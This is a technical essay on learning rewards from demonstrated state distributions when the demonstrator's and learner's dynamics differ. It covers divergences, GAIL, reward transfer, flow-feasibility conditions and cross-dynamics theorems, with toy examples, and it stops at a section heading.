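# Reward learning by matching visited states when demonstrator and learner dynamics differ

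## Learning a reward from visited states

In imitation learning, an agent learns a behaviour from recorded examples instead of from a hand-written reward function. A demonstrator supplies the recordings, and a learner trains on them. The usual setting assumes that both have the same body in the same environment, and that the recordings include the demonstrator's actions. In a harder setting, the learner's actions have different effects from the demonstrator's, and the learner must work out a reward or a policy from only the states the demonstrator visited.

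Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-Only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, trained Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, to walk under normal gravity, and then ran the policy in a copy of the simulator with half the gravity. The policy transferred badly, although the body, joints, available motor commands and task were the same. A recording made under normal gravity still shows how high the torso rides, how the legs swing and how fast the body advances during walking, but the motor commands that produced this motion suit a robot that weighs twice as much.

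### The decision process and its distributions

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in a state s and chooses an action a. It then receives a reward r(s,a) and moves to a next state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). These probabilities are the dynamics, written P_E for the demonstrator and P_L for the learner. For Ant, the state is a list of positions, joint angles and velocities, the action is a set of joint torques, and gravity affects P. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is a sum of rewards in which a reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t, and the discount factor γ is usually slightly below 1.

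A policy and a set of dynamics together determine where the agent spends its time. Three distributions record this:

- the state distribution, ρ(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s), the discounted share of time in each state;
- the state-action distribution, ρ(s,a) = ρ(s) π(a|s);
- the transition distribution, ρ(s,s') = Σ_a ρ(s,a) P(s'|s,a), the share of each pair of consecutive states.

*Learning from Observation*, a survey of imitation without actions (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), uses this normalised form, in which each distribution sums to 1. Gangwani and Peng leave out the factor 1 − γ, which only rescales the values. Under fixed dynamics, the state-action distribution determines the policy, since π(a|s) = ρ(s,a)/ρ(s), but the state distribution alone does not, because different actions can produce the same state visits.

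A world with two states, A and B, illustrates the definitions. Every run starts in A. The action "go" leads to B, where the agent stays for good, and the action "wait" keeps it in A. With γ = 0.9, a demonstrator that chooses "go" immediately has ρ_E(A) = 0.1 and ρ_E(B) = 0.9, and its transition distribution puts 0.1 on the pair (A,B) and 0.9 on (B,B). If the learner's "go" works only half the time, a learner that chooses "go" at every step, like the demonstrator, has ρ_L(A) = 0.1/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.182 and ρ_L(B) ≈ 0.818.

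### Why recorded actions lose their value

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, fits a policy to the demonstrator's state-action pairs by supervised learning. In the two-state world, the learner has cloned the demonstrator perfectly, but its state visits still differ from the demonstrator's. Gangwani and Peng explain that the same action in the same state leads the two agents to different distributions of next states, so the demonstrator's actions are of little use to the learner even when they have been recorded. The problem is worse in a larger world, where the learner can reach states that the demonstrator never visited. It has no recorded action to copy in those states and has to guess.

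Ordinary differences can cause such a mismatch, as well as exotic ones like halved gravity. Burnwal and colleagues point out that two robots of the same make can differ because of a mechanical fault, a draining battery, a slippery floor or a heavier load. They also describe a robot with a low speed limit that has to learn from a faster one. Often the demonstrator's actions are missing anyway, as when the recording is a video.

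States transfer better than actions when the dynamics change, provided that both agents describe their situation with the same variables. A given torso height, for example, is the same under either gravity. There is also some evidence that states carry most of the useful signal even when the dynamics are the same. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, compared behavioural cloning with methods that also match the states the demonstrator visits, and attributed most of those methods' advantage to matching state distributions. They had hypothesised that in common tasks the reward depends more on the state than on the action. Their imitation comparisons used standard simulated control tasks without a change of dynamics, so the results support matching states but don't show how well it works when the dynamics differ.

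### From a reward to a distribution

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that a given behaviour maximises. The problem has no unique answer, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's, and many less trivial rewards explain the same recordings equally well.

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning removes part of the ambiguity by making the best policy unique. It adds to the reward a bonus for randomness, so that the agent maximises

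E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r(s_t,a_t) + α H(π(·|s_t)) ) ],

where H is the entropy of the policy's choice in the current state and the temperature α > 0 sets the size of the bonus. The optimal policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α), where Q(s,a) is the expected return, future bonuses included, after taking a in s. At α = 1 an action whose Q is one unit higher is about 2.7 times as likely; at α = 0.5 it is about 7.4 times as likely. Worse actions become rare without disappearing, and a demonstrator's occasional lapses no longer contradict the model.

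Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning then looks for the reward that maximises the gap between the demonstrator's return and the best entropy-augmented return of any other policy. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved that if the reward can be any function of state and action, a policy trained on the recovered reward has exactly the demonstrator's state-action distribution. Learning the reward is the dual of finding the most random policy that spends the same share of its time at every pair (s,a) as the demonstrator. The recovered reward at each pair is the Lagrange multiplier on that pair's constraint.

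The proof assumes that demonstrator and learner act under the same dynamics. It also concerns exact matching, which Ho and Ermon regard as impractical because a finite recording doesn't include most state-action pairs in a large environment, and a learner that matched it exactly could never visit them. They therefore replace the strict constraints with a penalty that grows with the difference between the two distributions, which requires a way to measure that difference.

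### Divergences and the Wasserstein distance

Most methods draw theirs from the family of f-divergences. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0,

D_f(ρ_E||ρ_L) = Σ_s ρ_L(s) f( ρ_E(s)/ρ_L(s) ),

with an integral in place of the sum when states are continuous. The measure uses nothing but the ratio of the two densities at each state. The choice f(u) = u ln u gives the forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, D(ρ_E||ρ_L) = Σ_s ρ_E(s) ln(ρ_E(s)/ρ_L(s)). It becomes infinite if the learner never visits some state that the demonstrator does visit, and so pushes the learner to cover everything in the recording. The choice f(u) = −ln u gives the reverse KL divergence, D(ρ_L||ρ_E), which becomes infinite in the opposite case, when the learner enters a state that the demonstrator avoids. It tolerates omissions. Ghasemipour and colleagues use the customary names for the two tendencies, mode-covering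 and mode-seeking.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average m = (ρ_E + ρ_L)/2:

JS = ½ D(ρ_E||m) + ½ D(ρ_L||m).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and always finite. It reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69), when the two distributions have no state in common. Ho and Ermon omit the two factors of 1/2 from the definition, which doubles every value.

The 1-Wasserstein distance, W1, works on another principle. It treats ρ_E and ρ_L as two piles of probability mass and measures the least average distance over which one must move mass to turn one pile into the other:

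W1(ρ_E,ρ_L) = min over plans μ of E_μ[ d(x,y) ],

where d is a distance between states and a plan μ is a joint distribution of x and y whose marginals are ρ_E and ρ_L. Searching over plans is awkward when only samples are available, so methods use an equivalent dual form:

W1(ρ_E,ρ_L) = max over g of E_E[g(s)] − E_L[g(s)],

where the averages run over the two state distributions and g may be any function whose slope never exceeds 1, that is, |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ d(x,y). The function that attains the maximum scores the demonstrator's states as far above the learner's as the slope limit permits. In practice a neural network, the critic, approximates it.

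The four measures have the following values in the two-state world, where the demonstrator's shares are 0.1 and 0.9 and the learner's are 0.182 and 0.818.

| Measure | f(u), with u = ρ_E/ρ_L | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u ln u | 0.026 |
| Reverse KL | −ln u | 0.031 |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½ [u ln u − (1+u) ln((1+u)/2)] | 0.007 |
| 1-Wasserstein, A and B one unit apart | none | 0.082 |

We can check the last value with the dual form. Setting g(A) = 0 and g(B) = 1 gives averages of 0.9 and 0.818, which differ by 0.082. If A and B were ten units apart, W1 would be 0.82, but the three f-divergences would not change. W1 therefore depends on how we measure the distance d between states, and the right d is far from obvious for a robot whose state mixes angles, heights and velocities. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) replaces the Euclidean distance of earlier methods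 with one measured in a learned embedding that captures the environment's dynamics.

### Adversarial imitation

Nobody knows the densities ρ_E and ρ_L of a walking robot; what exists is samples. Ho and Ermon's algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning or GAIL, gets around this with a discriminator, a classifier D(s,a) trained to output the probability that a given pair came from the demonstrator. (Ho and Ermon label the classes the other way round, which changes nothing of substance.) The algorithm repeats three steps:

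1. Run the current policy and collect state-action pairs.
2. Update the discriminator to separate these pairs from the demonstrator's.
3. Improve the policy slightly by reinforcement learning, with −ln(1 − D(s,a)) as the reward, so that pairs resembling the demonstrator's pay more.

A perfect discriminator outputs ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_L), which gives the ratio ρ_E/ρ_L used to compute any f-divergence. Its success at classification equals, up to a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which the policy is trained to reduce. Burnwal and colleagues instead present GAIL as minimising the reverse KL divergence, but their derivation uses the reward ln D − ln(1 − D), which belongs to a later variant, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). Ghasemipour and colleagues assign Jensen-Shannon to GAIL and reverse KL to AIRL.

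GAIL works well when the demonstrator and learner share the same dynamics. On simulated locomotion tasks, Ho and Ermon's learner almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. On a humanoid body, it equalled the demonstrator's performance with every dataset size they tried, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of it. GAIL can also be adapted to recordings without actions by giving the discriminator a state, or a pair of consecutive states, as input.

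However, GAIL does not produce a usable reward. The discriminator's output changes with the policy, and once the policy's distribution matches the demonstrator's, the optimal discriminator outputs ½ everywhere, which favours no action over any other. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this changing signal with a stationary reward, a fixed function with which a policy trained from scratch would reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour.

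### Two procedures under different dynamics

When P_E and P_L differ, one has to choose which of them to use when comparing the distributions. Papers describe both options as imitation or transfer across dynamics, even though the two differ greatly.

One option is reward transfer. The algorithm runs trial policies under the demonstrator's dynamics P_E, compares the states they visit with those in the recording, and adjusts a reward function until a policy trained on it reproduces the recording. It then freezes the reward, and the learner trains on it from scratch under P_L. Ni and colleagues use this method to learn a reward from a normal ant and train an ant with two disabled legs. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) formalises the idea as two decision processes with the same reward but different dynamics, as when engineers record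 drivers on a closed test track and want a policy for city streets. The learner in the new environment is trained to maximise the recovered reward, not to imitate the old policy.

This route needs a stationary reward and some access to P_E, through a simulator or at least through data. It also makes the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning more serious, since two rewards that explain the demonstrator equally well under P_E may lead to different behaviour under P_L. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) report in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that recordings from a single decision process identify only some components of the reward, and that the result transfers only to dynamics for which those components suffice. Hao and colleagues show that if one estimates the reward first and then uses it in the new problem, its error affects the new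 value estimates at first order. They remove this effect by solving the equations of both environments together. Both analyses assume that the recordings contain actions, so a learner that observes only states has less information than they require.

The other option is direct matching. The learner acts under its own dynamics P_L from the start, and the algorithm compares the states it visits with the recording and rewards it for reducing the difference. This doesn't require simulating the demonstrator. Gangwani and Peng take this approach with a single recording of 1,000 states and no other access to the demonstrator's environment, though their method, I2L, places an intermediate target between the two agents. They also ran GAIL on Ant using only recorded states. It performed well when the learner had normal gravity, like the demonstrator, but failed when the learner had half the normal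 gravity.

The two procedures can disagree even in the two-state world. If the agents swap abilities, the demonstrator's "go" works half the time and the learner's always works. The recorded shares are then 0.182 in A and 0.818 in B. No policy can spend more time in B under P_E, so reward transfer infers a strong preference for B, and a learner trained on that preference goes to B at once and spends 0.9 of its time there. Direct matching takes 0.818 as the target, which the learner hits exactly by choosing "go" with probability one half at each step. It therefore deliberately copies a delay that came from the demonstrator's failed actions. The recorded states alone cannot determine which outcome is better, because that depends on whether one wants the demonstrator's goal or its visible behavior.

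A perfect match is always possible under P_E, because the demonstrator's own policy produces the recorded distribution, but it may be impossible under P_L. With the original abilities restored, the learner's "go" fails half the time, and no policy can raise its share in B above 0.818. The demonstrator's distribution, with a share of 0.9, is therefore outside the learner's reachable distributions, which are those that some policy of the learner produces under P_L.

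## When the learner can reproduce the demonstrated state distribution

In the two-state world, it is easy to see that the learner cannot reproduce the demonstrator's state distribution. In larger worlds it is rarely as easy to tell, but if the numbers of states and actions are finite, one equation determines whether the learner can.

### The flow condition

An agent can be in state s' for two reasons: it started there, or it moved there from the state before. Suppose that the learner starts from the same distribution μ0 as the demonstrator. Then ρ_E is reachable exactly when some policy π satisfies, for every state s',

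ρ_E(s') = (1 − γ) μ0(s') + γ Σ_s ρ_E(s) Σ_a π(a|s) P_L(s'|s,a).

The first term on the right is the share that comes from starting in s'. The second is the total flow into s' when the learner follows π and divides its time among the states as the demonstrator did.

Every policy's own state distribution satisfies this equation, so the condition is necessary. It is also sufficient, because the equation has only one solution for a given π. If two distributions solved it, their difference would equal γ times that same difference carried forward one step under π. A step cannot increase the total difference, and γ is below 1, so the difference must be zero. Any ρ_E that satisfies the equation is therefore the state distribution of π.

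Since ρ_E is known, the only unknowns are the probabilities π(a|s), and they enter without squares or products. The test is a linear feasibility problem, with one equation per state plus the requirement that the action probabilities in each state are non-negative and sum to 1. A standard solver either returns a policy or proves that none exists. In the two-state world, let p be the probability that the learner chooses "go" in A. The equation for A is

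0.1 = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × (1 − p/2),

which would require p = 2. With the agents' abilities swapped, the equation is 0.182 = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.182 × (1 − p), and p = 1/2 solves it.

We can also describe all reachable distributions at once by treating the products x(s,a) = ρ(s)π(a|s) as the unknowns, which keeps the equations linear. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the set of solutions as a convex polytope, a flat-faced solid in a space with one dimension per state-action pair. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) defines one such polytope for discounted rewards and a different one for average rewards. Each point in the polytope corresponds to a policy, which we recover by dividing x(s,a) by its sum over all actions in state s. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for tasks of fixed length, using a policy that chooses uniformly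 in states it never visits. Summing over actions turns the polytope of state-action distributions into one of state distributions. In the two-state world, this is a line segment along which the learner's share in A ranges from 0.182 to 1.

Convexity gives a second way to recognise an unreachable target. A hyperplane separates any point outside a convex polytope from the polytope, and here that hyperplane corresponds to a reward function on states. So ρ_E is unreachable if and only if there is some reward function r(s) under which the demonstrator earns more than any policy of the learner. In the two-state world, a reward of 1 for each step in B shows that ρ_E is unreachable, since the demonstrator averages 0.9 and the learner at most 0.818. The learner can match ρ_E despite different dynamics if it can do at least as well as the demonstrator under every reward function on states.

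Nobody can run this test directly on a real robot, because the robot's states are continuous, P_L is unknown, and a recording gives only a sample of ρ_E. Sampling can even make a reachable target look unreachable. For example, if a demonstrator's "go" works half the time and only one run is recorded, there is a one-half chance that the demonstrator leaves A on the first attempt and the recording shows a share of 0.1 in A. A learner with the same dynamics cannot reproduce that share on average, although it can reproduce the demonstrator's true distribution by acting in the same way.

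### Matching transitions requires more

Let q_E(s'|s) be the probability that the demonstrator's next state is s' when it is in s, averaged over its actions. The demonstrator's transition distribution is then ρ_E(s,s') = ρ_E(s) q_E(s'|s). A learner can match it only if, at every state s that the demonstrator visits, some choice of action probabilities satisfies

Σ_a π(a|s) P_L(s'|s,a) = q_E(s'|s) for every s'.

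In other words, the demonstrator's next-state distribution must be a mixture of the next-state distributions that the learner's actions produce.

If the learner can produce the demonstrator's transition distribution q_E(s'|s) at every visited state, the flow condition holds. The demonstrator's state distribution satisfies the flow equation with q_E(s'|s) in place of the inner sum over actions. Since the learner's actions can produce q_E, we can replace it with the sum over those actions, which gives the learner's flow condition. The learner and demonstrator then have the same state and transition distributions.

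The reverse does not hold. The flow condition constrains only the total arriving in each state, so more arriving from one state can make up for less arriving from another. The transition condition does not allow this. With n states, the flow condition consists of n equations, while the transition condition can involve as many as n².

A demonstrator and a learner can have the same state distribution even when their transition distributions do not overlap. An example is a ring of three states, 0, 1 and 2, where both agents start in a state drawn uniformly at random. The demonstrator can only move clockwise, from 0 to 1 to 2 and back to 0, and the learner can only move anticlockwise. At every time step each agent is equally likely to be in any of the three states, so both state distributions are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for every γ. The demonstrator's transition distribution puts 1/3 on each of the pairs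 (0,1), (1,2) and (2,0), and the learner's puts 1/3 on each of (1,0), (2,1) and (0,2). Every f-divergence between the state distributions is therefore zero, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the transition distributions is ln 2, its maximum.

The exact match between the two state distributions depends on the uniform start. If both agents begin in state 0 and γ = 0.9, the demonstrator's shares in states 0, 1 and 2 are 0.369, 0.332 and 0.299, while the learner's are 0.369, 0.299 and 0.332. At γ = 0.99, the shares for states 1 and 2 differ by only 0.003, so the direction of travel would barely affect a comparison of state distributions. This is because the ring's states record only position. Ant's state also includes velocities, so an ant that walks backwards occupies different states from one that walks forwards.

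### A diagonal path on a grid

In the ring, the learner matches the states perfectly without matching any transition. More often, it can't match either the states or the transitions perfectly. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2022) describes a demonstrator that crosses a grid diagonally, from the bottom-left cell to the top-right one, and a learner that can only move horizontally or vertically. The learner can travel in the same general direction and visit all the demonstrator's cells, along with some neighbouring ones, but it can't reproduce any of the diagonal steps.

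Suppose that the diagonal has five cells and that we count every visit equally. The demonstrator visits each cell once. A learner that must move horizontally or vertically at every step can't visit two diagonal cells in a row, because any such move from a diagonal cell leaves the diagonal. Its shortest crossing takes eight moves and so makes nine visits, at most five of them on the diagonal. A staircase path reaches this maximum, with 5/9 of its visits on the diagonal.

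A learner that may also stand still can do much better. If it spends ten time steps on each diagonal cell and passes once through each of the four cells between them, only 4 of its 54 visits are off the diagonal.

| Path | Visits | Share of visits on the diagonal | Share of each diagonal cell | Steps from corner to corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator, hopping diagonally | 5 | 1 | 0.200 | 4 |
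| Learner, moving at every step | 9 | 5/9 ≈ 0.556 | 0.111 | 8 |
| Learner, ten time steps per diagonal cell | 54 | 50/54 ≈ 0.926 | 0.185 | 53 |

The learner could bring its shares as close to the demonstrator's as we like by waiting longer, but it already takes 53 steps over a crossing that took the demonstrator four. Whether this is good imitation depends on the task. A courier who pauses at every door still visits the right places, but someone who pauses while copying a sprint misses its main feature, speed. If the state included speed, the waiting would make the two state distributions differ.

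Waiting also works only because we counted all visits equally. Under discounting with γ = 0.9, a learner that spends its first ten time steps on the first cell puts 0.651 of its total weight there, while the demonstrator puts only 0.1. No other schedule works either, because of the flow condition. The learner doesn't start on the second diagonal cell, and the demonstrator's distribution puts no weight on the neighbouring cells from which the learner could enter it. The only remaining inflow is from waiting on the cell itself, which returns a fraction γ of the cell's share. That share would have to equal γ times itself, which is possible only if it is zero.

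Without discounting, the flow equation no longer captures this obstacle, but the learner in the grid still faces it. "Always wait" then satisfies the flow equation for the demonstrator's distribution, because waiting leaves any distribution unchanged. But a learner that starts in the first cell and always waits never reaches the second. *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (2026) studies how to steer a state distribution to a chosen target under fixed dynamics. It likewise requires more than that the controlled dynamics leave the target unchanged, and its stability theorem adds conditions under which other starting distributions converge to the target.

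Adversarial methods that compare transitions also have trouble on the grid. Gangwani and colleagues point out that if the learner cannot produce any of the demonstrator's transitions, a sufficiently flexible discriminator can separate the two sets perfectly. Its output is then no use for telling which of the learner's own transitions are better, so their method trains the learner on an intermediate policy that respects P_L.

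### Do good policies visit the same states?

Both examples use dynamics chosen to make a point. Halving gravity or adding a heavier load might greatly change a robot's actions but barely change its path. Xue, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *State Regularized Policy Optimization on Data with Dynamics Shift*, claim that optimal policies have similar state distributions across many environments with a similar structure and different dynamics. If they are right, the demonstrator's distribution in such environments is close to one that the learner can reach and should aim for.

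Their first evidence comes from a simulated pendulum, which a motor must swing up and balance. They trained one policy with gravity set to 5 and another with gravity set to 10, then plotted how often each policy visited each combination of angle and speed. Both policies visited small angles and low speeds most often, but their motor torques peaked at different values. Halving and doubling the friction produced the same pattern. However, this task favours the claim because it has one best resting point, where any successful controller will spend most of its time.

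The theoretical argument is easiest to follow when transitions are deterministic and the reward depends only on the state the agent leaves and the state it enters. We can then draw a graph with an arrow from s to s' wherever some action leads from one to the other. The best policy follows the best path through this graph. Two agents whose graphs have the same arrows have the same best paths, even if they need different actions to follow them. Xue and colleagues call two decision processes "homomorphous" if they share the same arrows. When transitions are deterministic, this also guarantees the transition condition above, since the learner can reproduce any state change that the demonstrator makes.

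Rewards often depend on actions too, for example through a penalty on large torques, and the same route may then cost the two agents different amounts. The main theorem limits this effect with four quantities:

- ε_m bounds how far apart the next states are when both agents take the same action in the same state;
- λ1 bounds how fast the reward changes with the action;
- λ2 bounds how far apart two actions can be, relative to the distance between the next states they lead to;
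- Δ, the action gap, is the smallest loss in expected return from taking any action other than the best one.

To copy a step of the demonstrator's, the learner has to change the action by at most λ2ε_m, which changes the reward by at most λ1λ2ε_m. Over the whole discounted future, these changes add up to at most λ1λ2ε_m/(1 − γ). The theorem states that the two optimal state distributions are identical if

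Δ > (2 − γ) λ1 λ2 ε_m / (1 − γ).

The required action gap depends on the robot. Using the constants that Xue and colleagues report and γ = 0.99, the gap must exceed 0.35ε_m for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose reward hardly penalises torque. For Ant, whose reward penalises torque much more, it must exceed 35ε_m. When torques can take any value in a range and the expected return varies continuously with them, some slightly different torque is always almost as good as the best one, so the action gap is zero and the condition fails. Strictly, the theorem suits agents with a finite set of distinct actions, unlike the simulated robots in the paper's experiments.

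A second theorem needs no action gap and covers approximate matches. If the reverse KL divergence from the learner's state distribution to the demonstrator's optimal one is at most ε_s, the learner's return falls short of its own optimum by at most

(λ1λ2ε_m + 2λ1 + √2 R_max √ε_s) / (1 − γ),

where R_max is the largest reward in one step. For Hopper at γ = 0.99, a divergence of 0.01 contributes about 54 to this bound, out of a largest possible return of 380. This is useful if the learner can get that close, and the proof takes it for granted that some policy of the learner matches the demonstrator's distribution exactly.

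That assumption is safe when outcomes are deterministic but not when they are random, although the definition of "homomorphous" covers both cases. The two-state world is a counterexample. From A, both agents have some chance of reaching B and some chance of staying in A, so their maps have the same arrows. If being in B is rewarded, both agents do best by choosing "go" immediately, yet their optimal shares in B are 0.9 and 0.818. The arrows show which moves are possible, but the shares also depend on how reliably each agent can make them.

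The experiments support this only indirectly, because all the learners also received the true reward. The 2023 method trains a classifier to separate states with high estimated returns from the rest, then adds a bonus based on the classifier's output to the task's reward. On twelve datasets recorded under mixed dynamics, this raised the average score of an existing method, MAPLE, from 0.53 to 0.61. A bonus based on both states and actions raised it only to 0.54, which fits the idea that states carry over between dynamics better than actions. In another test, policies were trained in Hopper with ten times the usual medium density. They earned returns of 44, 913 and 3,748 when the reference states came from a random, a mediocre and an expert policy, respectively, in the original environment. These results show that states from other dynamics can help an agent that already receives the task's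 reward, but not that they are enough for a learner that has only a recording.

### Where the claim fails

Xue and colleagues name several exceptions. Mazes with different obstacles require different routes, and in a stock market, high transaction fees can outweigh everything else. A task may also have several optimal policies with different state distributions. For example, Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, can keep its balance in many ways. The researchers suggest this is why their method beat every alternative on only half of the datasets for that robot.

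Two years later, Xue, Feng and colleagues (2025), a group with the same first author, called the general claim unreliable in *Policy Regularization on Globally Accessible States in Cross-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*. They built a small grid world with two lava blocks, one of which changes its row between runs. The best route in one layout passes through a state that the best route in another layout never visits. In this grid world, the 2023 method improved only slightly on ordinary reinforcement learning. When the movable block was in the last row, both methods did badly because they treated cells that were useful in other layouts as good.

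Their other examples are more realistic. A self-driving car can safely go fast on an empty road, but the same speed leads to collisions in dense traffic. Since speed is part of the car's state, the optimal state distributions differ. In an obstacle-course game, the best players pass close to a swinging hammer on one map but can keep well away from it on another.

The 2025 paper proposes imitating only "globally accessible" states, those that some policy can visit under each of the dynamics. Its experiments give a rough idea of where the older assumption fails. They used data from simulated robots with normal and tripled body mass and from a medium of normal and tenfold density. Averaged over four datasets per robot, the restriction raised the score from the 2023 method's 0.47 to 0.58 on Hopper and from 0.22 to 0.28 on Walker2d. It made almost no difference on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner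 (0.49 and 0.50). In separate tests with wind and other changing conditions, Xue and colleagues also found only a marginal gain on HalfCheetah. Their explanation is that this robot cannot fall over, so a change of dynamics makes few states inaccessible to it.

However, a learner may be able to visit every demonstrated state and still be unable to reproduce the demonstrated state distribution. Both states of the two-state world are globally accessible, as are the five diagonal cells of the grid. To allow for detours, Xue and colleagues replace the requirement of identical arrows with a weaker one. Wherever one agent can go from s to s' in one step, the other must be able to do so within M steps, and the detour may change the return by at most R_s, in a sense they define precisely. The older requirement is the special case M = 1 and R_s = 0. Their lava world satisfies the new one with M = 3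 and R_s = 0.03.

Under this requirement they prove that a learner's return falls short of the best achievable under any of the dynamics by at most

(2R_s + 6λ + 2R_max ε) / (1 − γ),

where λ plays the role of λ1 above, and ε bounds the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the learner's state distribution and the optimal distribution over accessible states. Even a small R_s can make this guarantee empty. In the lava world λ is zero, but with a perfect match and γ = 0.99 the permitted loss is still 0.06/0.01 = 6, and a perfect run earns at most 1.

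The theorem also assumes that the learner has already come within ε of the target, but the detour requirement does not guarantee that any policy can get that close. For example, suppose the demonstrator on the diagonal grid can move horizontally and vertically as well as diagonally. Each agent can then copy any single move of the other in at most two steps, so M = 2 satisfies the requirement. But a learner that has to keep moving still spends nearly half its time off the diagonal.

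## The view that matching visited states is enough

A learner that cannot reproduce the demonstrator's state distribution can often come close to it, and the simplest view of the problem holds that this is enough. On this view, the learner should match that distribution as closely as P_L allows and ignore the order of the states and the actions that led to them.

### What a close match guarantees

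Suppose that the true reward r(s) depends only on the state and always lies between −R and R. The return J of any policy is then the average of r over its state distribution, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). Therefore

J_E − J_L = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ_s [ρ_E(s) − ρ_L(s)] r(s)

≤ (R/(1 − γ)) Σ_s |ρ_E(s) − ρ_L(s)| = (2R/(1 − γ)) TV(ρ_E,ρ_L).

TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in state probability. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no state in common.

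Neither line contains a transition probability. The dynamics affect the returns only by limiting which distributions each agent can produce. The factor 2R/(1 − γ) is the difference between the highest and lowest conceivable returns, so a learner with a TV of 0.05 loses at most 5% of that range.

In the two-state world, TV is 0.082. With a reward of 1 in B, −1 in A and γ = 0.9, the demonstrator's return is 8 and the learner's is 6.36. The difference of 1.64 equals the bound, so no tighter bound can be derived from TV alone. Most algorithms minimise a KL divergence instead, but this also limits TV through Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2). For example, if the KL divergence in either direction is 0.02, TV is at most 0.1.

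The same reasoning is common in ordinary imitation learning. *A Strong Baseline for Batch Imitation Learning* (2023) calls it well known that a bound on the total variation (TV) distance between the demonstrator's policy and the learned one also bounds the loss of reward. *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes two goals. The learner can aim for a per-step reward within ε of the demonstrator's for every reward function between 0 and 1, or for a small TV distance between its state-action distribution and the demonstrator's. These goals are equivalent because the largest reward gap over all such functions equals the TV distance. If the reward depends only on the state, the learner has to match only the states, and it may be able to do so with quite different actions.

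However, the bound guarantees only the demonstrator's return, which can be lower than the best return the learner could get. Suppose again that the demonstrator's "go" works half the time and the learner's always works. With a reward of 1 in B and 0 in A, a learner that perfectly matches the demonstrator's visited states gets a return of 8.18, while one that goes to B at once gets 9.

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) studies a loss of this kind. It compares a learner trained on demonstrations from other dynamics with one trained on demonstrations from its own, and gives an example where standard maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning leaves a gap between the two. Its remedy is to mix the learner's policy with an "opponent" that heads for the state where the demonstrator spent less time. Only the mixture has to match the recording. In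 the two-state world, the opponent would always wait. If it makes half the decisions, the mixture matches only when the learner always chooses "go", and the learner acting alone then earns the full 9. This works perfectly only because the opponent's share equals the demonstrator's failure rate. With a smaller share, the learner would still wait some of the time, and with a larger one, the mixture could not match the recording.

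The bound also excludes action costs. If each action costs between 0 and C, the learner may lose up to a further C/(1 − γ).

Ghasemipour and colleagues warn that state matching is not strictly an imitation method, because different policies can have identical state distributions. Burnwal and colleagues note that it does not always ensure behaviour similar to the demonstrator's. In the ring of three states, for example, the two agents earn the same return under every reward on states. A reward for travelling in a particular direction must depend on more than the recorded state. A defender of state matching can answer by adding velocity to the state, so much of the disagreement depends on whether the state includes everything that matters to the task.

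### Targets that no agent has produced

State matching partly grew out of research on exploration, where there was no demonstrator at all. Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, let a designer choose a target distribution p*(s), usually a uniform one, and trained a policy to minimise the reverse KL divergence D(ρ_L||p*). This is equivalent to maximising the average of

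ln p*(s) − ln ρ_L(s),

which is positive in states that the agent visits too rarely and negative in states that it visits too often. Without the second term, the agent would simply head for the most probable state of the target.

Suppose the target in the two-state world is the demonstrator's distribution, and the learner always chooses "go", which works for the learner half the time. The expression is then 0.095 in B and −0.598 in A. The higher value in B favours spending more time there, but the learner is already going there as often as it can. Training therefore settles at the closest distribution the learner can reach.

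Reaching such an endpoint is harder in a larger world, because the reward changes whenever the policy does. Lee and colleagues fit a density model to the states visited so far, train the policy against it, and repeat. In a grid world with two halves, this simple alternation made the policy swing back and forth between them. They prevented this with fictitious play, in which the policy and the density model each respond to the average of the other's past versions. This produces a collection of policies, and the agent picks one at random at the start of each episode.

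Lee and colleagues write that the target distribution "does not even need to be realizable by any policy". Ghasemipour and colleagues make the same point about their version of the method. It uses samples from the target instead of its density, and a discriminator instead of a density model. They trained a simulated arm to trace a sine curve on an imaginary cylinder. They also tried to teach it to push an object, using only lines and points in space generated by a short script. The arm made some progress on the pushing task, but they described its performance as far below what reinforcement learning achieves with the task's own reward.

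Gu, Diaz and colleagues (2021) call this approach "distribution sketching" in *BRAXLINES*, a software toolkit for designing behaviours. The toolkit also offers a simpler reward, ln p*(s), which stays fixed during training. They found that this reward is sometimes competitive with full matching on targets with several peaks. It would even do better than matching in the two-state world with the abilities swapped, because it sends the learner straight to B. For a walking robot, though, it would favour the most common posture in the recording, while walking requires a cycle of postures.

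All three papers accept a target that the learner cannot reach, which is reasonable when the target is a rough sketch. But how much return the learner could lose still depends on how much of the target it leaves unmatched.

### How f-IRL turns a mismatch into a reward

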